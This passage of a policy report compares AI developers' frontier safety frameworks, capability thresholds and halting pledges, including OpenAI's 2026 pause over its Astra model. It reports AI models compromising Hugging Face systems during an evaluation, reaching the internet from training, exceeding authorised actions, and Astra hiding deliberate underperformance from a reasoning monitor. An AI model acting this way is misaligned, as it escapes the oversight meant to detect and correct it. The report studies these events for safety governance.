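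Meta has a sensible reason for the third step. A test scenario may omit a real obstacle, such as the difficulty of buying a controlled material, and success in the test would then exaggerate the danger. However, Meta would be revising its threshold just after learning that its model had crossed it, when it would have a strong incentive to find another barrier.

The word "uniquely" also limits Meta's threshold. SaferAI observes that it makes the threshold relative to existing capabilities, so a model that enables a scenario would not cross the threshold if people could already carry out that scenario by other means.

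xAI's threshold contains an actual number. The company built a private set of harmless and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This is a test of the model's refusals, and says little about what the model could do if someone got past them. A model with very dangerous knowledge passes if it refuses often enough.

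A 5% answer rate may also offer less protection than it appears to. Suppose a user rewords a restricted question 14 times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer:

chance of at least one answer = 1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

A model may refuse some questions every time and answer others every time, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure could be much lower or higher. xAI's threshold does not distinguish between these cases. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test without the questions. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks.

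Magic, a developer of coding models, uses LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, to decide when serious testing must begin. If a model scores above 50%, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned mitigations to its policy before substantial further development. Its threshold for biological weapons is a capability, such as helping a non-expert synthesise a "viable pandemic agent".

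METR found no capability thresholds in the three remaining new frameworks, from Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, which could be a first step towards a risk threshold, but SaferAI could not connect the scores to any scenario of harm. Naver includes biochemical weapons among its misuse concerns and gives its board, or the board's risk committee, the final decision, but doesn't state what result would be too dangerous. Cohere concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code, and excludes nuclear risks and self-replication because it considers research on them immature. Cohere's framework probably isn't what the governments at Seoul meant by thresholds for intolerable risk.

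### What became of "intolerable"

The main argument for capability thresholds is that they are easier to test than risk thresholds. Microsoft adds that qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" across models and contexts while people are still learning how to assess frontier risks. That flexibility is useful to a company whose tests might be wrong, but also to one that wants to release a model.

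At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In most of the frameworks, a model that reaches the threshold does not yet pose an intolerable risk. The Forum recommends using the common biological threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or strengthen its safeguards. It also says companies with several tiers act "well before intolerable risk levels are reached".

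Under these thresholds, a risk is intolerable when a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate. Amazon requires safeguards that "appropriately mitigate" the risk, OpenAI wants it "sufficiently minimized", and Meta looks for "adequate" mitigations. These words are as open to interpretation as "adequately" in the Seoul text. One company might accept a refusal system that stops casual users, while another might want safeguards that stop a determined expert. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

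Some companies do define how bad an outcome must be. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither definition includes a limit on how far a model may raise the chance of such an event, and Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe didn't include one either.

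### Explanations, examples and outside input

The Seoul commitments asked companies to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable risk. Companies did better at giving examples than at explaining their choices. Meta's scenarios describe who would carry out an attack and what they would be able to do. xAI divided the creation of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps so that it could aim its safeguards at the critical ones. SaferAI considered this the leading published risk model in any of the frameworks. Microsoft's tiers are less vivid but still contrast people of different skill levels. Amazon's description of a non-expert who can reliably make and use a weapon can be read as an example, though it is also the threshold itself.

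The companies explain much less about why they chose these thresholds. OpenAI and Meta give criteria for choosing which risks to track, including that a risk should be plausible, measurable and severe. These criteria explain why biological weapons are on the list, but not why the threshold is set at "meaningful" help or how much help counts as meaningful. SaferAI found that no company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The companies also published no probability or severity scores that would let a reader reconstruct their reasoning.

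Companies also promised to set thresholds "with input from trusted actors". The clearest evidence of outside input concerns tests and safeguards:

- SecureBio helped xAI to build its question set, and xAI says governments, non-profits and testing firms help it to find the steps at which safeguards would hinder an attacker.
- Magic promises to develop its dangerous-capability tests with input from relevant experts.
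- SaferAI contributed to the writing of G42's framework.
- The Forum held discussions with academics, companies and government participants about biological thresholds.

The Forum's discussions reached full agreement only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps people with little skill. They did not settle how much help counts as "significant", and the Forum suggested that a common definition might be useful in future. SaferAI gave almost every company 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information shared in industry forums. Companies may have consulted their governments privately, as the Seoul text encouraged, but if so they left it out of their frameworks.

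### Conditions for halting

METR compared the frameworks on nine elements. By December 2025, it had found some kind of deployment safeguard, accountability measure and update procedure in all twelve, and measures to protect model weights in all but Naver's. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. This gap matters especially for capability thresholds, because a dangerous model can appear safe if testers don't try hard enough to reveal what it can do.

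Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development, one more of each than in March. The Seoul commitments required both. Only six companies had both, and Cohere had neither.

| Company | Condition for halting deployment | Condition for halting development | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% |
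| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% |

METR's columns may show a "yes" for a vague commitment. For NVIDIA, METR quotes a passing reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which does not specify when a pause would be necessary. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose safeguards are inadequate, but METR found no corresponding promise about development. Amazon could therefore keep training the model, which the Seoul wording does not allow if the risk stays above the threshold.

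SaferAI rated the strength of the halting commitments and gave no company more than 50%, the score that Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each received. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI did not address withdrawing a model already in use and that xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Microsoft's promise scored 25% or less, which is surprising because it is worded much more firmly than xAI's.

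### What SaferAI measured

SaferAI's study, first released in December 2025, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. For each framework and criterion, the researchers published a score from 0% to 100%, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A score of 25% meant that the framework partly addressed the criterion, with limited information, and 50% meant that it gave decent information with important gaps. One researcher scored three of the four areas of risk management, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

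The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other companies scored below 10%.

Meta's result shows why these scores are so low. Meta earned 75% for describing the outcomes it would not accept, but only 10% for expressing its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and it did not document how it chose that tolerance. Most companies at least partly described unacceptable harm, but they left out what a reader would need to tell whether a given level of residual risk was within the limit.

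SaferAI also reported that no company sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 seems to be such a standard. SaferAI may have classed it as a measure of the model's risk instead, but someone who read only the summary could conclude that no company had set such a limit.

The scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a careless one could score well by making detailed promises it does not keep. The researchers also assessed whether a framework contained a provision, not how good it was. A company could therefore earn points for a clear threshold set far too high to prevent a catastrophe.

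The standard is demanding. SaferAI adapted its criteria from nuclear power, aviation and finance, where companies have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers call the result an aspirational benchmark. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal from which they derived the criteria, which is a possible conflict of interest. Another is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose SaferAI's work for G42 and publish the reasoning behind G42's scores, so readers can check them.

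Other assessors ranked the companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%, partly because it also considered safety research and reports on individual models. A difference of a point or two in SaferAI's ranking therefore means little, but its low scores for risk tolerance are more convincing because anyone can check whether the frameworks state a probability.

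SaferAI's 2026 revision discusses later events but does not rescore the companies. Its assessment of Anthropic covers the May 2025 policy, and METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had released five more versions by mid-2026. The closest thing to an update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

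According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the index covered nine companies. They included Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), as well as Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that had not signed at Seoul. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, with two companies receiving an F.

### Whether the science is too young

The companies defend vague thresholds mainly by arguing that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough to set precise ones, and the Forum supports them. Google DeepMind declines to attach explicit limits to its thresholds for models that might undermine human control, because it considers them exploratory. SaferAI accepts part of this argument and writes that low scores may be natural in such a new field.

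A false number could do harm because readers might trust it far more than the evidence justified, for example if a company announced that its model added less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. A company may also choose something it can count easily and end up measuring only a small part of the risk, as xAI's answer rate shows.

But SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median score, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. At least one company had already published each of these provisions, so the state of the science cannot be the reason the others left them out.

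The gap was widest in governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies had no dedicated risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Companies can appoint an auditor or name the person who can stop a release without waiting for better biology tests.

The defence is stronger for setting and measuring limits on risk. Even a company that followed every best practice would have scored only 39% in this area, where the median was 17%. No company had published a probability for the others to copy, and plausibly nobody knew how to produce a good one.

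The 54% is not quite proof that companies could easily do better. SaferAI warns that a practice that works at one company may not suit another. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a great deal with little sacrifice because it may never have to pause anything.

The defence does not cover everything the companies promised at Seoul. Even without a reliable estimate of the probability of an attack, they could have described the harms they considered unacceptable as specifically as Meta did. They could also have explained why they chose words such as "material" and "meaningful", including by saying that they had made a judgement without good data.

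## What happened when models reached the thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of its thresholds. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and began releasing it two days later. Each time, the company judged its own mitigations adequate. Only Astra led to an announced pause, which covered part of the work on the model and lasted a few weeks.

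Both companies also loosened their promises because of competitors. From April 2025, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

### Two precautionary ratings in 2025

The threshold for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic had ruled this ability out for every earlier model. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it did not claim that the model had the ability. In one of the company's trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

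Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model at this threshold. The company released Opus 4 on 22 May with classifiers that screened conversations for help with these weapons, and with more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic did not have to pause under its pledge.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The change was arguably reasonable, since an employee with access to the weights is very hard to stop, but a company that could not meet its standard in time would also have had a reason to make it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, observes that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies log and justify their revisions.

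In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, which is the threshold for High in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires OpenAI to protect a High model to its High security standard, and to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching the threshold, and it had the safeguards ready at release.

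More than a year later the evidence was still ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again gave a High rating for biology as a precaution, and OpenAI said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer.

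Counting refusals this way prevents testers from mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it can also make a model look more dangerous because its developer has trained it to refuse more often. OpenAI attributed some of Astra's large gains on the biology tests mostly to this effect.

### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

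The *Preparedness Framework* has two rules for a model that reaches the Critical level. In the table of thresholds, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. In the main text, it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

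The table would allow a halt to end once OpenAI had written the standards, even if it had not yet met them, whereas the main text would also require the safeguards to work.

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical, the highest level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and by then it already suspected that Astra was Critical. The company had published a separate framework in May to explain how it met new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

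### The August pause and the September release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It introduced stricter security requirements, including isolated testing environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the weights. It then paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet them.

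An unnamed White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

The pause delayed training and evaluation at OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was also on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

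OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. The rollout began on 3 September.

The formal rating therefore did not stop any work. OpenAI had already paused work because of its suspicion of 7 August, and it had resumed the large run four days before it confirmed that suspicion. Acting early was sensible, and the framework calls for extra safeguards when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical. But OpenAI paused only some of the work on Astra, and "halt further development" would ordinarily mean stopping all of it.

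OpenAI could argue that the rule requiring a full halt did not yet apply in early August, because it had not confirmed the rating. By September it could also argue that its new requirements were the missing Critical standards. In *Path to Astra* it wrote that safeguards for such a model must "robustly prevent" malicious use and rapidly contain unauthorised actions by the model. An outsider could not use these requirements to judge whether a given safeguard was good enough.

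### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI had Astra attack widely used, well-protected software in a laboratory. Its experts supervised the tests for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a web browser and combine them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protective barrier. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

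Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results when it tested Astra on 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A developer that wanted to avoid a Critical rating could have emphasized Irregular's findings and argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the stricter interpretation, which is some evidence that it applied the threshold honestly. The choice might have been harder if a Critical rating had meant cancelling the release.

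### Whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI considered two ways Astra might cause severe cyber harm: a malicious user might exploit it, or the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account bans provide further protection, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not an attacker's chance of success. But *Path to Astra* does not give the refusal rate that OpenAI required, so readers cannot tell whether a lower result, such as 85%, would also have passed.

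OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber features, first to a small group of testers and later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that involved creating a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4% under its standard settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue access, according to the system card. Much of the protection for this capability therefore depends on OpenAI giving access to the right people.

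OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also disrupt legitimate users' work by wrongly flagging harmless activity and interrupting long tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

Four private organisations tested whether users could get past Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI itself found new ways to get Astra to help with attacks, and says it added mitigations for them.

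The evidence on unauthorised actions is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave its models very difficult or impossible tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

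Astra was also better than its predecessor at concealing its reasoning. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose and avoid detection. On one set of questions, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better in several other tests, but OpenAI still concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect deliberate underperformance by Astra.

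This is a problem for capability thresholds because a company might rate a model below a threshold it had reached. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra underperformed of its own accord. The concern matters less for the Critical cyber rating, since Astra had already shown the dangerous capability.

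OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership determined that they were sufficient. They relied on an internal report that contains details OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. The framework requires this report to assess the residual risk, but *Path to Astra* gives no figure for it. Outside organisations supplied evidence, but OpenAI made the decision.

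### Did the halting commitment work?

The halting commitment made at Seoul applies only when mitigations cannot keep a model's risk below the threshold. After a partial pause, OpenAI concluded that mitigations could make Astra safe enough, so the commitment was never triggered.

The threshold still had an effect. OpenAI had published it more than a year earlier, and when early results suggested that Astra might have reached it, the company paused valuable work and told the public why. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise to act if capabilities outpaced safety. None of the 2023 pledges to governments would have required the pause.

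The rollout began 27 days after the first announcement. A well-prepared company should be able to add safeguards quickly, but a company with a low standard could also finish quickly, so the short pause does not show whether the rule was weak. A stricter test of the rule would come if a developer could not make a valuable model safe for a year. By the end of 2026, no company had publicly reported such a case under a capability threshold.

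### Pauses that thresholds did not cause

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026 for reasons other than a model's measured capability.

In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model Critical, so the models in the incident were below the level at which the framework calls for halting development.

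Under the framework, a model with a High cyber rating needs safeguards against its own harmful actions before large-scale internal use. But OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and evaluation in which models used tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

A network misconfiguration let an OpenAI model in training reach the live internet in September. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

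Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

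| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped some uses of frontier models in research after the July breach | Incident |
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Incident, with Astra's possible rating as a further reason |
| Paused Astra work that missed new security requirements | Capability threshold |
| Kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August | Incident and capability threshold |
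| Paused work on its most capable models in September | Incident |
| Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |

The causes of the two-week pause and of the hold on the largest run overlap, because OpenAI cited both the threshold and the incident in its statement of 18 August. The public record does not show how long the largest run would have waited for either reason alone.

GPT-6.1 Astra may be closer than GPT-6 Astra was to the kind of case the Seoul commitments were meant to cover. If the newer model was at least as capable as its predecessor, it was probably also Critical. OpenAI treats good alignment as one of the safeguards a Critical model needs, so the failed tests would then mean that the model's mitigations were inadequate, and OpenAI did not release it. This is an inference, because OpenAI described the decision in terms of safety standards and did not mention the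 threshold.

Capability thresholds measure what a model can do, so they don't cover the behavior seen in the incidents. A model can misbehave well before it reaches a dangerous level of skill. The Seoul text would also allow a company to set a threshold for misbehavior, such as a maximum share of tests in which a model exceeds its authority.

OpenAI moved partly in this direction. Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and by November models needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable, and said that frontier training should be done without live internet access. The Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review its decisions but are not required to, which leaves some decisions to the teams doing the work.

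### OpenAI's provision on rivals

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for minimising them. The revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels, so OpenAI no longer has to bring a model's score down to "medium" before deploying it. Instead, it has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

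The change corrected an oddity, since safeguards reduce risk without making the model less capable. But "medium" at least had a published definition. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, thought the new version was clearly better, but wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was underspecified. He said the sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance OpenAI needed, and that the document was therefore not "much of a commitment".

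A new section dealt with competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- Its change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

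OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release could raise the risk to the public so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If attackers can already use an unprotected model, refusing to help them does little good.

A developer could meet the third condition while exceeding its own risk limit. Suppose its limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, as in the earlier hypothetical, and a rival releases a model that adds a risk of 4 in 10,000. The developer could relax its safeguards until its own model posed a risk of 3 in 10,000, which is three times its limit, and still be more careful than the rival.

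Whether this would meet the first condition depends on how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway. If all of them would have, the developer's release might add almost nothing. If half could not access it, the release might add 1.5 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The developer would have to estimate how attackers choose between products, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer.

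Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI published it. SaferAI's researchers later objected more broadly that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together over time, since each could truthfully say that another had gone first.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI did not invoke the provision and said it had strengthened its safeguards. But competitors can also affect its ordinary decisions. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly.

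The Seoul commitments require a company to keep the residual risk below its threshold, with no exception for what competitors release. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards and the risk rose above the level it had called intolerable, it would break the most natural reading of that promise. It could try to avoid this by defining its threshold as the risk a model adds to what already exists, since the Seoul text lets companies consider context. This might satisfy the letter of the commitments, but the danger OpenAI accepted would then depend on the least careful company in the market.

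### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, except in extreme emergencies. The company dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its planned safety work.

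Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, told Time magazine that he saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed tripwires, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm. Publishing reports can inform the public about a growing risk, but it does not oblige the company to stop.

Anthropic's argument has some force, and ARC Evals had anticipated it in 2023. But ARC Evals wanted a developer in this position to have exhausted the alternatives and to declare that its scaling was no longer safe. The old policy treated unsafe scaling as an emergency measure. Under version 3.0, the promise to pause does not apply if the developer lacks a large lead, as most companies in a close race do.

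Anthropic's policy conflicts with the Seoul wording more directly than OpenAI's does. Suppose Anthropic had a model whose risk it could not bring below its own threshold, while a competitor was a month behind. The Seoul commitments would require Anthropic to halt, but its own policy would not. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let companies change their approaches if they publish their reasons, as it did, but it is unclear whether this applies to the commitment to halt.

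In August 2026, a week after OpenAI announced the slowdown of Astra, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios noted that this reversed the companies' usual roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. Anthropic's statement may well have been correct. Its old policy would not have required a pause either if the safeguards were adequate, but the company had since dropped its pledge to pause if they were inadequate.

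### Competitors who do not halt

Both revisions respond to a problem that the Seoul commitments leave unsolved. A company that halts bears the full burden, while the public gets only part of the benefit if another company builds an equally dangerous model. The halt may still be worthwhile, because it removes one source of danger and may give governments and other developers time to react. But its value depends on how far behind the competitors are and whether they also stop.

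A rule based on the size of a company's lead does not solve this. If three developers are each a month apart and adequate safeguards would take six months to build, the two followers have no lead, and the leader could reasonably say that a month is not significant. All three would continue, even if each would have preferred that everyone stop. This would happen at any level of danger, because the rule depends only on the distance between the companies.

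Under an unconditional promise, by contrast, the most careful company halts and the others overtake it, possibly with worse safeguards. Its leaders know this in advance, so they have a strong incentive to interpret the threshold leniently or rewrite the policy when a model comes close. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge after a little under two and a half years, without ever having announced a pause under it.

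Astra shows that a developer can sometimes pause despite competition. OpenAI held back work on a leading model for several weeks without a binding promise from its rivals to do the same. It had its own reasons to pause, because a cyber-capable model that escaped its controls could attack OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company had just been through a damaging incident. A developer has less self-interest in pausing at a biological threshold, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

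## Who else could set the limits: governments, experts and laws, 2024 to 2026

A limit that applied to every developer would ease the problem of competitors who do not halt. On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies announced the Seoul commitments, governments promised to work on such limits. They hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit of February 2025, but neither that summit nor the one in New Delhi a year later produced a common threshold. Laws in the EU, California and New York now address thresholds for severe risks but mostly let companies choose them.

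### The ministers' promise at Seoul

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The full text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories included the United States, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so fifteen of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments were based in a country that signed. The exception was Zhipu.ai, which is based in China. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

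The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which is much weaker than a promise to adopt a limit by then.

They described two groups of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The examples do not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. The passage on oversight covers a model's "capability or propensity", so unlike most company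 thresholds, it would apply to misbehaviour like that in OpenAI's incidents of 2026.

The companies had promised to identify the level of risk they would find intolerable and to halt if they could not keep a model's risk below it. The ministers promised only to identify where risks become severe, and a common threshold for severe risk does not settle how much risk may remain after safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical, a model adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack before safeguards and 0.5 in 10,000 after them. Governments could agree that the first figure is severe, which would establish that the model needs safeguards. Company A, with its limit of 1 in 10,000, would still release the model, while Company B, with its limit of 0.1 in 10,000, would still halt.

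The ministers also did not commit to any action if a company's model reached a threshold, such as stopping the company or even requiring a report. The UK government's press release described the statement as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds" for AI development and deployment. The ministers' sentences about thresholds do not include the word "shared", and each country could arguably have kept the promise by identifying its own thresholds.

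### From Seoul to New Delhi

Most of the visible work on the promise went through the OECD. In July 2024 the OECD opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asking how to set thresholds, how to measure real systems against them, and what a developer should have to do if a system exceeded one. It received 45 responses. That autumn it also surveyed 166 experts, and its expert group on AI futures heard the preliminary results in November, according to the OECD (2025).

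On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session at a university outside the city. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation fields. The session's stated purpose was to promote shared understanding and "facilitate greater international consensus", and the agenda included no decisions.

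The organisers' summary, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, describes agreement on which dangers to watch. Developers had often set thresholds for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy. Participants warned that this agreement might partly be groupthink, and that the evidence is much better for cybercrime than for autonomous models. Some doubted that AI could have probabilistic limits like those in aviation, since there are few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The summary ends with open questions, including what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold, though the companies had given an answer to that one nine months earlier.

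At Seoul, ministers planned for the AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, to share evaluation datasets and write guidelines for safety testing. Any common threshold requires this work, because two countries cannot apply the same limit if their tests give different results. But being able to measure how much a model helps a novice does not give an institute special authority to decide how much help is too much, and the ministers did not grant that authority.

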